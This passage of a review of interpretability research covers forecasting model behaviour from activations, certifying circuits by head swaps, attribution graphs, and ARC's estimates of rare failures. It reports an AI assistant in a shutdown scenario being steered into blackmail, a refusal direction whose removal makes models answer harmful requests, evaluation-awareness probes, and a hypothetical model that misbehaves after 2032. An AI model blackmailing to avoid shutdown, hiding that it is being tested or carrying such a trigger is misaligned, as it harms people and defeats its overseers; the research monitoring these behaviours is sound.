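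The advantage in the price task also depended on how the researchers read the output. The model often writes a long reply, and they got the 0.86 by extracting the "yes" or "no" from it. When they compared the first tokens of the replies instead, counterfactual simulation scored 0.62, slightly below confidence. On longer Harry Potter passages, the model's confidence in the words of its answer scored 0.93, compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

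### What the method requires

Researchers must propose an algorithm before they can search the network for its variables. The exam questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only shared algorithm Huang and colleagues could use was selecting an option by its position. Researchers can use this variable to tell whether the model has clearly selected an option, but not whether it has the subject knowledge the question requires. On familiar exam questions, confidence was a slightly better predictor than counterfactual simulation.

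The method also needs labelled examples, although counterfactual simulation needs only ones that the model gets right, which helps when mistakes are rare. Distributed alignment search assumes that the variable lies along straight directions. With k known prompts, counterfactual simulation takes about k times as much computation to check an answer as the model takes to produce it, so Huang and colleagues left Llama-3-70B out of their tests of that method.

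Counterfactual simulation is used to assess an answer that the model has already produced. This helps in deciding whether to trust the answer, but it isn't a forecast in the ordinary sense. Value probing and correctness probes can both work from the prompt alone, and correctness probes need no algorithm.

### Forecasting success before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built about the simplest correctness probe possible. They asked six open models trivia questions, averaged the activations at the end of the questions each model went on to answer correctly, and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. The result is a single direction. A new question's score is its activation's position along that direction:

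score = (activation − midpoint of the two averages) · direction ÷ length of direction

They compared this with the confidence each model gives when prompted, and with a classifier that uses only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the AUC-ROC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. The direction and the text classifier were both trained only on trivia questions.

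| Questions | Direction | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The direction transfers well to other factual questions, where the text classifier loses much of its accuracy. On trivia, the text classifier scored about 0.05 higher than the direction for each of the other five models. So if a developer expects more questions of the same kind, the activations may add nothing. They help when the questions change, as Huang and colleagues also found for the variables they tested.

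About 160 examples were enough to find a fairly good direction. The direction also captures something like confidence, since questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. Some wrong answers had high scores, such as Mistral 7B's answer of 1892 for A. A. Milne's birth year, which was 1882.

The direction clearly failed on maths word problems, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60 across the six models, and more trivia examples didn't help. Directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from different narrow datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so there may be no single variable for whether a model will answer correctly.

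### When the model reasons first

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on maths and programming problems instead of transferring them from trivia. On maths problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUC-ROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the problem and 0.61 for one based only on the problem's length. But for a general Qwen model of the same size, the length-only classifier did better than the linear probe (0.73 against 0.68).

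They then varied how much GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned before answering. The forecasts became worse as the model became better:

| Amount of reasoning | Model's accuracy | Linear probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

A small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.76 at the highest setting, so part of the information was still there in a form that a linear probe can't use. The small network did not help with a related forecast, in which Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts at 4,000 competition problems. The rank correlation (1 when the predicted and actual orders match, 0 when they are unrelated) fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the small network.

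One likely reason is that when a model reasons at length, much of the outcome depends on what it generates after the prompt. A probe at the last token of the prompt can detect how hard the problem looks, but not whether the model will make a mistake 2,000 tokens later. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained separate probes on ratings of how hard the same problems were for human students. These probes predicted the ratings much better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84 at every amount of reasoning. Extra reasoning by the model doesn't change how hard a problem is for students.

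Even an imperfect forecast can be useful for choosing which model to run, since that requires only a reasonable ranking of the problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it. On one maths benchmark, this matched the best model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

To make up for the missing part of the computation, *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the activations that the model will have while it answers, then applies a behaviour probe to those predictions. In all four groups tested, this did better than probing the prompt's activations directly, although some gains were small.

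### Knowledge of the model or of the question

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may detect knowledge specific to that model, or only that the question is hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests which by predicting one model's success from another model's activations on the same question. If those activations work as well as the first model's own, the probe relies on properties of the question.

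In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B would solve each of 444 programming tasks on its first attempt. A probe on the activations at the last prompt token had an AUC-ROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. When Di Cicco removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with length, the probe still scored 0.842. Length is therefore not the main explanation, but the tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe could do well by telling the tiers apart. The wording of a task evidently reveals a lot about its difficulty, since on the same benchmark Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-frequency classifier scored about 0.86 for a small Qwen coding model, only 0.05 less than their linear probe.

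Studies with stronger text baselines find smaller gains. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one baseline used each question's category, and the model's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 62% across categories. Activations improved on this baseline's forecasts of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. For the most obscure questions, they made the forecasts 2.5 points worse.

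*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about 0.05 in AUC-ROC over a baseline that combined the model's output probabilities with features of the question. It also compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the difference. A probe on the activations near the start of the output ranked the right attempt higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The estimate is rough because there were only 73 pairs, but this comparison is better evidence than the AUC-ROC gain that the activations contain information the question does not.

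Once a model has answered, the text of its answer can also be a strong baseline. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of that text matched or beat probes on the activations when models wrote their answers freely.

### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

The same kind of direction can also predict how fine-tuning changes a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for each trait, such as sycophancy, as the difference between a model's average activations when it displays the trait and when it doesn't. They then fine-tuned two open models, with seven and eight billion weights, on a range of datasets and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. This movement correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned model displayed the trait. Vectors for other traits also gave correlations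 of 0.34 to 0.86, so the movement partly reflected a general shift rather than a change in one trait.

Measuring that movement requires a fine-tuned model. To predict trait changes before fine-tuning, Chen, Arditi and colleagues compared the training responses with the original model's responses to the same prompts. If the training responses lie further along the sycophancy vector, training on them should make the model more sycophantic. This difference also predicted how traits changed after fine-tuning, and the researchers used it to find problematic examples that a language model had missed when screening the text.

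Forecasts of single replies from trait vectors are less impressive than the correlations suggest. The position along a trait's vector at the end of the prompt had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.83 with the trait in the reply. But most of this came from distinguishing system prompts that encouraged the trait from ones that discouraged it, which anyone could do by reading them. The correlations were weaker among prompts of the same kind.

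### One variable or many

A small map should work when one variable mediates the behaviour, meaning that the rest of the network affects the answer mainly through it. The indirect object task nearly meets this condition. Huang and colleagues read the position of the repeated name, the same information that four heads pass on in GPT-2 small. Most of the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues' repaired circuit recovered came from a changed signal in those heads, so someone monitoring the signal might have caught those mistakes without knowing that the object in the sentence caused them.

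The model must also have computed the variable. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tests this with an ant that moves around a grid. The model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. The proposed position alone does not indicate the answer, so a text-only control scored exactly 0.50. On short paths, a probe on the activations scored 0.70 and the model's output margin scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54. There was little for the probe to detect because the model had not worked out the position.

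*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes a related argument about what to predict. Something in a model's activations must determine whether it refuses to answer or makes something up, because the model itself produces that behaviour. The truth of an answer also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether the answer is true. For example, a model that has learned a false date may recall it exactly as it recalls a true one.

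A variable that controls the model's answer can still be a poor predictor of whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found that sets of directions that did better on the interchange test generally predicted correctness better. But some variables in early layers passed the test almost perfectly and predicted little, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Predicting mistakes requires reading a variable at or after the point where the computation goes wrong.

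Small maps should predict worst when many components each contribute a little. In the in-context learning circuit that Gao and Gao mapped, dozens of heads each add a little to the margin, so reading one of them would reveal little. A direction in the residual stream might still capture their sum, but only after most of them had contributed, and by then the network would have computed most of the answer. Even a single direction can act through many connections. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) needed about 8% to 11% of the later connections to reproduce most of the effect of a direction that controls refusal.

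The other danger is relying on a cue that merely correlates with the behaviour, since it may predict well on one dataset and fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to predict, just before a model began to reason, whether it would write a marker associated with awareness of being tested. The best of ten probes had a median AUC-ROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and its results on two of them were compatible with chance. Another direction reached 0.931 on one benchmark but fell below 0.5 on ordinary user conversations.

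## Predicting what changes when the network is altered

Predicting the effect of a change to the network is a stricter test of a map than predicting ordinary outputs, because a cue that only correlates with a behaviour can predict it well until somebody changes the network. Two maps can give the same predictions for everything the intact network does but different predictions for what happens when an engineer alters one part.

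*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks that behave the same way in a test but work differently inside. Each has four units, which are either on or off and all update together. In the parity network, a unit turns on when an odd number of the other three are on, with an error rate of 15% to 22%. In the chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time. An experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 in the parity network and from unit 3 in the chain. The output matches the input 57.8% of the time in both networks, so no number of these trials can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials.

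Suppose an engineer replaces unit 4 with a coin flip. In the chain, unit 4 comes after the output, so the output still matches the input 57.8% of the time. In the parity network, the output depends on whether an odd number of units 2, 3 and 4 are on, so randomizing unit 4 makes the output random, and it matches the input only half the time. Someone with a map of the wrong network would have predicted every ordinary trial as well as possible but mispredicted the effect of this change.

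### Equal accuracy, different parts

Ordinary training also produces networks that behave alike but work differently. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state in six hidden units. The networks were trained to classify the number of ones so far as odd or even, and all 30 got all 64 test sequences right.

The researchers used interchange interventions to find out which units stored the answer. Suppose a network has read 110, which has an even number of ones. They replace the values of some of its hidden units with those from a run on 100, which has an odd number, and let the network continue with 010. The sequence 110010 has three ones and 100010 has two, so the network should answer "even" if the replaced units carry the running count. A set of units passes if the answer matches the copied state more than 90% of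 the time. The smallest passing set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

They ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. They paired prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, and replaced the outputs of some heads at the last position with their outputs on the other prompt. They counted the swap as a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, as well as each head alone and every pair among all 144 heads. They repeated this for five models with the same architecture that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

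| Model | Accuracy on the task | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
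| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads, while each of the other models needs two. The seed may not be the reason, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different data. The seed alone has an effect at the 95% threshold, where three of the five models need two heads and two need three.

These whole numbers exaggerate some differences and hide others. In the seed 21 model, the best pair's success rate varied between 93.7% and 96.3% over the second half of training, so the number of heads needed to reach 95% success went from two to three and back, while accuracy on the task barely changed. The success rates are more useful for prediction. Swapping the best pair of heads switches the answer less than half the time in GPT-2 small and more than 90% of the time in the other five models, a difference that nobody could have predicted from the models' accuracy.

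The heads' locations also differ. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), and all belong to the group of four that signals which name is repeated. In each of the other models, one head of the pair is in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. A developer who retrains a model from scratch should therefore expect to map it again before predicting the effect of changing a particular head.

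### Three heads or 26

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, whereas He and colleagues found three. Both figures can be right because the two experiments leave different parts of the network running.

In the swapping experiment, the researchers first run the whole network on the second prompt, so earlier heads have already detected which name is repeated by the time the three heads produce their outputs. They then insert those outputs into a run on the original prompt, where the rest of the network, including the name movers, still works and turns the signal into an answer. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit, so the circuit has to cover every step from detecting the repetition to copying the name.

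| | Three heads | 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's heads | 2% | 18% |
| What happens to the other heads | They keep running normally | Averages replace their outputs |
| What the experiment tests | Whether these heads can switch the answer | Whether these heads can do the task |
| Result | The answer switches on 90.5% of pairs | The circuit keeps 87% of the average margin |

Knowing the three heads is enough to predict that copying their outputs from another prompt will usually switch the answer. It does not help predict the effect of deleting the name movers, which depends on the backup heads. Even knowing the 26-head circuit is not enough to predict the effects of some deletions.

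### What it costs to be sure

On GPT-2 small, He and colleagues could test every prompt in a fixed collection, but larger models have too many possible prompts and sets of heads to test them all. Researchers normally try some candidate sets on a batch of prompts and report one that passes, but when there are many candidates, one can easily pass by luck. On claims that were false by half a percentage point, this practice gave the wrong answer 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

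To avoid such errors, one can keep testing until the evidence is strong enough, and He and colleagues worked out the minimum number of tests this takes:

average number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ D*

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of certifying a false claim. D* is the information distance, the average evidence one intervention gives for distinguishing the real network from the most similar network in which the claim would be false. If D* is zero, as it is for the parity network and the chain when only inputs and outputs are visible, no amount of testing is enough.

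Take the claim that some set of at most three hidden units in a recurrent network switches the answer more than 90% of the time, and suppose that the best set really succeeds 94% of the time. The most similar network in which the claim is false has a success rate of exactly 90%. The distance is the KL divergence between the two rates:

D* = 0.94 × ln(0.94 ÷ 0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.01023

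For a 5% chance of error, ln(1/0.05) is about 2.996, and dividing by 0.01023 gives 293 interventions. In practice, the researchers' procedure took a median of 1,280, partly because it doesn't know in advance which of the 42 candidate sets will work. The cost rises quickly as the true rate approaches the threshold:

| True success rate | Minimum interventions | Median actually used |
|---|---|---|
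| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.125% | 344,000 | 1,320,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. This is why certifying that two heads are enough took a median of 391 interventions in the seed 81 model, where the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, while certifying three heads in GPT-2 small took 93,916. In simulated audits of the six language models, the procedure certified none of the false claims in 3,600 attempts.

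Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more work than finding a set that works, because one has to rule out every smaller set. Most sets fail so clearly that a few interventions can rule each one out, but a model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs of heads.

### Auditing seven language models

He and colleagues then applied the method to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the indirect object task, naming a country's capital, and answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, although not every model did all three. For each model and task tested, they searched for small sets of heads that switched the answer and ran a pilot to estimate how often each set did so. Before running the final test on newly drawn prompts, they wrote down what they expected to certify and how many interventions it would take.

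The tests certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. Every certified set also beat its threshold on a separate sample of prompts. The three uncertified claims all concerned a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time and each test reached its limit of 200,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims, so the forecasts were good and, if anything, their ranges were slightly too wide.

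The 220 successes show that researchers can predict the average effect of a specific alteration and plan the size of the test in advance. They do not show that researchers' guesses about circuits are nearly always right, because the team only registered claims that had already passed the pilot by at least 0.2 percentage points, so most were likely to be true. Model size had little effect on the number of interventions needed. At the 90% threshold, the indirect object claim for the largest model took 777 interventions, while the claim about capitals for the smallest took 14,093 because its best set succeeded only 90.7% of the time, just above the threshold.

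Small sets of heads were enough to switch the answer in every case. In the largest model, between two and seven of the 784 heads could do so on the indirect object task at the 90% threshold. Models with equal accuracy again needed different numbers of heads. Three Qwen2.5 models named capitals almost perfectly, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

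These predictions are all about averages. If a set of heads switches the answer on 94% of prompts, the certificate doesn't identify the 6% on which it fails. A swap also counts as a success whenever the new answer outranks the old one, even if the model would write something else. For one model on the multiple-choice task, the correct letter outranked the alternative on 98.3% of prompts but was the most likely next token on only 7%.

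The same method worked for refusals. The researchers looked for a single direction in the residual stream whose removal would stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In the five models that normally refuse most such requests, it took 120 to 200 tests to certify that removing the direction would work more than 90% of the time. With it removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, down from 65–91%. Adding a direction of this kind made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The scoring only checked the first 12 tokens of each reply for phrases such as "I cannot", so it didn't measure whether the models gave useful answers.

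Knowing a single direction, which is a tiny part of these models, is enough to predict a large change in behaviour. But He and colleagues found the direction by testing candidates on the model. Predicting the effect of an alteration that nobody has tried is harder.

### Choosing between similar features

Feature maps should help predict the effects of altering a network, since they label thousands of directions in advance. But as Shi and colleagues point out, a network may not use a feature even if the feature can be described accurately in words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example. When a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?", two of the active features look almost identical. Both respond to text about green and directly promote tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

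The two features activate different later features. The one with no effect connects mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal (hex) codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The other connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". If this is right, the first feature should affect the answer when the model is asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

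To see whether connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting exactly one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one, and repeated the question with the features in different orders. The score is

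normalised rank = (position of the correct feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

If the correct feature comes second out of four, the score is 1/3. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
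| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.457 means the correct feature ranks 2.8 on average, and a score of 0.355 means it ranks 2.4. Guessing would give an average rank of 3. The usual descriptions are therefore almost useless for this purpose, and adding the connections helps only a little.

Even this improvement is uncertain, because there were only ten groups and asking about the same group several times does not make up for that. If the language model gave the same answer every time it was asked about a group, and those answers were unrelated to the truth, its average score would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12, so 0.355 is not far outside what chance could produce. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The task is also easier than a real forecast in one respect, because every group contains a feature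 that works.

Like Cao and colleagues, the researchers weighted each connection by how the two features it links behave on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced the version of this weighting that the researchers used, say it can rank connections highly even when their weights are extremely small, and that it deals poorly with features that suppress others.

Anthropic also tried the approach on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and could blackmail that person. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. This is a single case, but such predictions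 would help a developer decide which features to monitor.

### Testing the paths in an attribution graph

An attribution graph gives more detailed predictions because it includes estimates of how strongly each active feature influences every later one on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested these estimates by changing features in the original model and observing the effects.

Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the score of the answer. Inhibiting A is almost certain to lower B, because the experiments hold attention patterns fixed, which makes A's direct effect on B just a multiplication by a fixed weight. The informative result is whether C and the answer then change as the graph predicts.

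For "calc: 36+59=", the results mostly fitted the graph, which correctly showed which part of the calculation would break when features were inhibited, but not what the model would answer. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the path that calculates the last digit but left the path for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

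The researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features a removal will affect most. The comparison used only the rank order of the effects and ignored their sign, so it doesn't test whether the graphs predict how large a change will be or whether a feature will become more or less active.

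Setting a feature to zero often changed the answer too little, so the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its original strength. They also usually tried the change over different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to confirm that a path exists, but someone predicting the effect would have to choose the strength and the layers beforehand.

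Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change to the whole original model and the whole replacement model, with its error nodes in place, and compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even when the sizes of the shifts match as well as possible, so most of the error at that layer seems to come from the difference in direction.

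The predictions became much worse over later layers. The direction of the shift drifted gradually, but the errors in its size grew so large that the researchers called the effect catastrophic. They suspect this happens because the replacement model holds fixed the factors that the original uses to rescale its activations. In the original, a larger activation increases the rescaling, which limits the shift. Holding attention fixed in both models also makes the test easier than predicting the effects of a real alteration, which could change where the heads attend.

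Separate transcoders for each layer did not solve the problem. Their errors were smaller one layer after the change but accumulated slightly faster after that. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the intact model's activations better, but they predicted the direction of the shifts slightly less well and their size considerably less well. A feature map that leaves less variance unexplained therefore does not necessarily give better predictions about an altered network.

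## Predicting error rates and rare failures from the weights

Attribution graphs and swapping experiments both begin with runs of the network. It is harder to work out how often a model fails from its weights alone. ARC calls such an estimate a mechanistic estimate, and compares it with counting failures in random runs.

### Where counting works

If a model gives the right answer with probability p, the share of right answers in n random runs typically differs from p by about

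standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model with 95.3% accuracy, counting the correct answers in 10,000 runs measures the accuracy with a standard error of √(0.953 × 0.047 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0021, or about 0.2 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the model's size, so a larger model takes more compute per run but doesn't require more runs.

Counting failures in a sample is a poor way to estimate the rate of rare ones, because the sample usually contains none. If 10,000 runs happen to include one failure of a kind that occurs once in a million runs, the estimate is one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. For a small failure rate f and n runs, counting has an average squared error of about f/n, while always guessing zero has a squared error of f². Counting is therefore worse than guessing zero whenever f is below about 1/n. Measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% would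 take about 100 billion runs.

Such rare failures matter mainly because a change in the inputs can make them much more common, as Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work. He imagined a model that infers the current year from the documents it receives and behaves well until 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but the model might detect the inconsistencies. They could instead fill in details such as the president's name at random, so that a few articles are convincing, and estimate how often the model misbehaves across the collection. They wouldn't have to find a convincing article, but the rate could be far too low to measure by counting failures.

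### Multiplying instead of counting

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a failure occurs only when three conditions hold at once, each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent. The failure rate is then

(1 ÷ 10^6) × (1 ÷ 10^6) × (1 ÷ 10^6) = 1 ÷ 10^18

Seeing one such failure would take about 10^18 runs. ARC says estimating the three separate rates would take about three million, but that is optimistic, since a million runs would show each condition only once on average. With 100 million runs for each condition, the three rates would be accurate to about 10% and their product to about 17%. This would still take billions of times fewer runs than waiting for the failure.

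However, the estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If something in the network makes them always occur together, the true failure rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher than estimated. A few million ordinary runs would probably expose an error that large, but not a milder dependence that raised the rate to one in 10^12.

### A network with ten weights

ARC's AlgZoo networks, which have 8 to 1,408 weights, show how hard it is to deduce a failure rate for a trained network. The ones that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of random numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and have to output the position of the second largest. They read one number at a time, and after each one they update a set of neurons:

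new neurons = max(0, weights × old neurons + weights × latest number)

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the right answer is the position of the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. Its neurons end up holding

neuron 1 = max(0, second number − first number)

neuron 2 = max(0, first number − second number)

After reading 2 and then 5, they hold 3 and 0. The output weights turn these values into a score of 3 for the first position and −3 for the second, so the network picks the first.

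The trained network's weights are less tidy. ARC showed that the gap between its two scores always has the form

gap = a × first number − b × second number

where a and b are positive and the network is right if the gap is positive when the first number is larger and negative when the second is. The values of a and b depend on which neurons are active, which divides the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, checking which of a and b is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. For example, if both numbers are positive and the second is larger, the gap must be negative whenever a is smaller than b. The remaining two regions lie along the line where the two numbers are equal. There a and b would have to match exactly, and they match only to about one part in 2,048.

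The network's mistakes are therefore pairs of nearly equal numbers. On a plot of the first number against the second, they fill two thin wedges beside the diagonal, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Pairs of standard normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle:

error rate = (2 ÷ 4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1 ÷ 13,000

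This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The deduction takes a few operations, whereas counting would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

### Forty bits of coincidence

The same network illustrates surprise accounting, ARC's method of scoring an explanation by measuring its coincidences in bits. A check with one chance in two of succeeding adds one bit to the score, and a check with one chance in 2,048 adds 11.

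| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a and b match to one part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise left in the error rate after the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The explanation counts as full if training put at least 40 bits of selection into the weights. ARC thinks this is plausible because training probably had to push a and b together in both regions. Nobody measured the selection directly, so calling the explanation full is partly a judgement.

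Checking every region would not count as understanding a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the checks would soon take more bits to write down than the weights. They would also take more computation than sampling.

### Five neurons out of sixteen

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. An estimate for a single network can be right by luck, so the researchers also added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over the altered networks. They think they "more-or-less" understand this network fully, but are less sure than they are about the smaller network.

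They have not managed this for a network with 432 weights and 16 neurons, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They did describe five of the neurons. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. The other three each hold the gap between the latest number and the largest so far, but two of them leave out one recent number when finding the largest. For example, after 3, 7 and 5, one neuron holds 7 − 5 = 2. Another leaves out the 7 and holds 5 − 5 = 0, so comparing the two shows that 7 was the largest.

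ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones. Its descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and it has not worked out how much the approximations affect the answer. ARC has therefore described nearly a third of the trained network's neurons but has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Running the network 10,000 times measures its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points and takes only about 29 million multiplications.

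ARC issued an open challenge to match sampling on this network, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough. Martin Keane, one of the people who took it up, found that the set of active neurons stays fairly stable after a large input, which lets him combine many steps into one linear calculation. He also found that the neurons' joint state follows a spiral over time, which the output weights convert into a position. These findings describe the mechanism but don't give a figure for its accuracy, and nobody appears to have met the challenge. In May 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as hard to design "even for tiny models".

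### The matching sampling principle

ARC nevertheless believes that such estimates exist for every network. Its matching sampling principle, which *Competing with sampling* sets out in full, is a conjecture about an estimator that receives a network's weights and a suitable explanation of them. With as much computation as n runs of the network, the estimator should achieve

average squared error ≤ variance of the network's output ÷ n

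which is the accuracy of n random runs. The explanation may be about as long as the weights.

The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but its working rule is that the estimator must not treat the inputs it has checked as representative of the rest. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 for each of about a million possible inputs, and a crude analysis of the weights gives an estimated average of 0. The estimator then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100 in a million until it has a reason to expect 1 from the other inputs too. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation for it, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right average. The rule is easier to justify for a model that behaves well on every test but badly on other inputs,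 because sampling from the tests would miss the bad behaviour.

The principle is only meant to match sampling, because some facts about a network have no explanation. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only ten matter. By chance, it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits, rather than the expected 50%. An explanation can specify which ten bits matter, but the only way to find the one-point difference is to check the combinations.

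As first stated, the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version requires an algorithm that finds the explanation alongside training, using about as much computation as training does. If that worked, training and explaining a model would together take about twice as much computation as training alone.

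Predicting a network's behaviour may require watching its training as well as examining its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the finished code except its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concludes that a network's structure has to be recorded as training creates it. This is an argument about the worst case, since ordinary training doesn't scramble weights on purpose. The paper also says that ARC does not yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of turning learned structure into better estimates, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

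### Accuracy with a guarantee

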